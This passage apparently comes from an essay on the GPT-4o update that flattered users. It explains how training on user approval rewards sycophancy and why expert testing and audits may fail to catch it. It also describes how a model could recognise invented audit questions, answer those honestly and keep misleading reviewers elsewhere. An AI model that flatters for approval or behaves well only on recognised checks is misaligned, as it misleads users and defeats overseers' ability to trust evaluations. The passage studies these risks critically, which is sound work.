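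Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because users' approval had also been part of the reward. Some expert testers, who were the closest OpenAI had to auditors outside the training loop, felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive. Its release process did not include an evaluation for flattery.

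OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the numbers look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. Acting on testers' objections, like acting on other audit results, will gradually favor flattery that testers don't notice. But OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Unless testers also judge many candidate versions of each update, their verdicts provide far less information about what they overlook than millions of thumbs-up ratings provide about users.

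The comparison with correctness fails when nobody can verify the sample. There is no answer key for whether a reply flatters someone too much, or for much advice about business strategy or politics. Experts can also share an error. If the specialists misread clause 12 the same way the reviewers do, or check difficult cases with an AI system that makes the same mistake, their verdicts are just approval from people with more time. Training could then raise both approval and measured correctness, and the company would think the system was improving.

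The answers to some questions become known later, when a court rules on a disputed claim or a forecast proves right or wrong. Court rulings may come years later, though, and they cover only the claims someone took to court. The company could also write policies of its own, so that it knows the answer to every question about them, and mix those questions into the reviewers' work. But invented policies tend to be tidier than real ones, and a system that learned to recognize them could answer those questions honestly and keep misleading reviewers about the rest.
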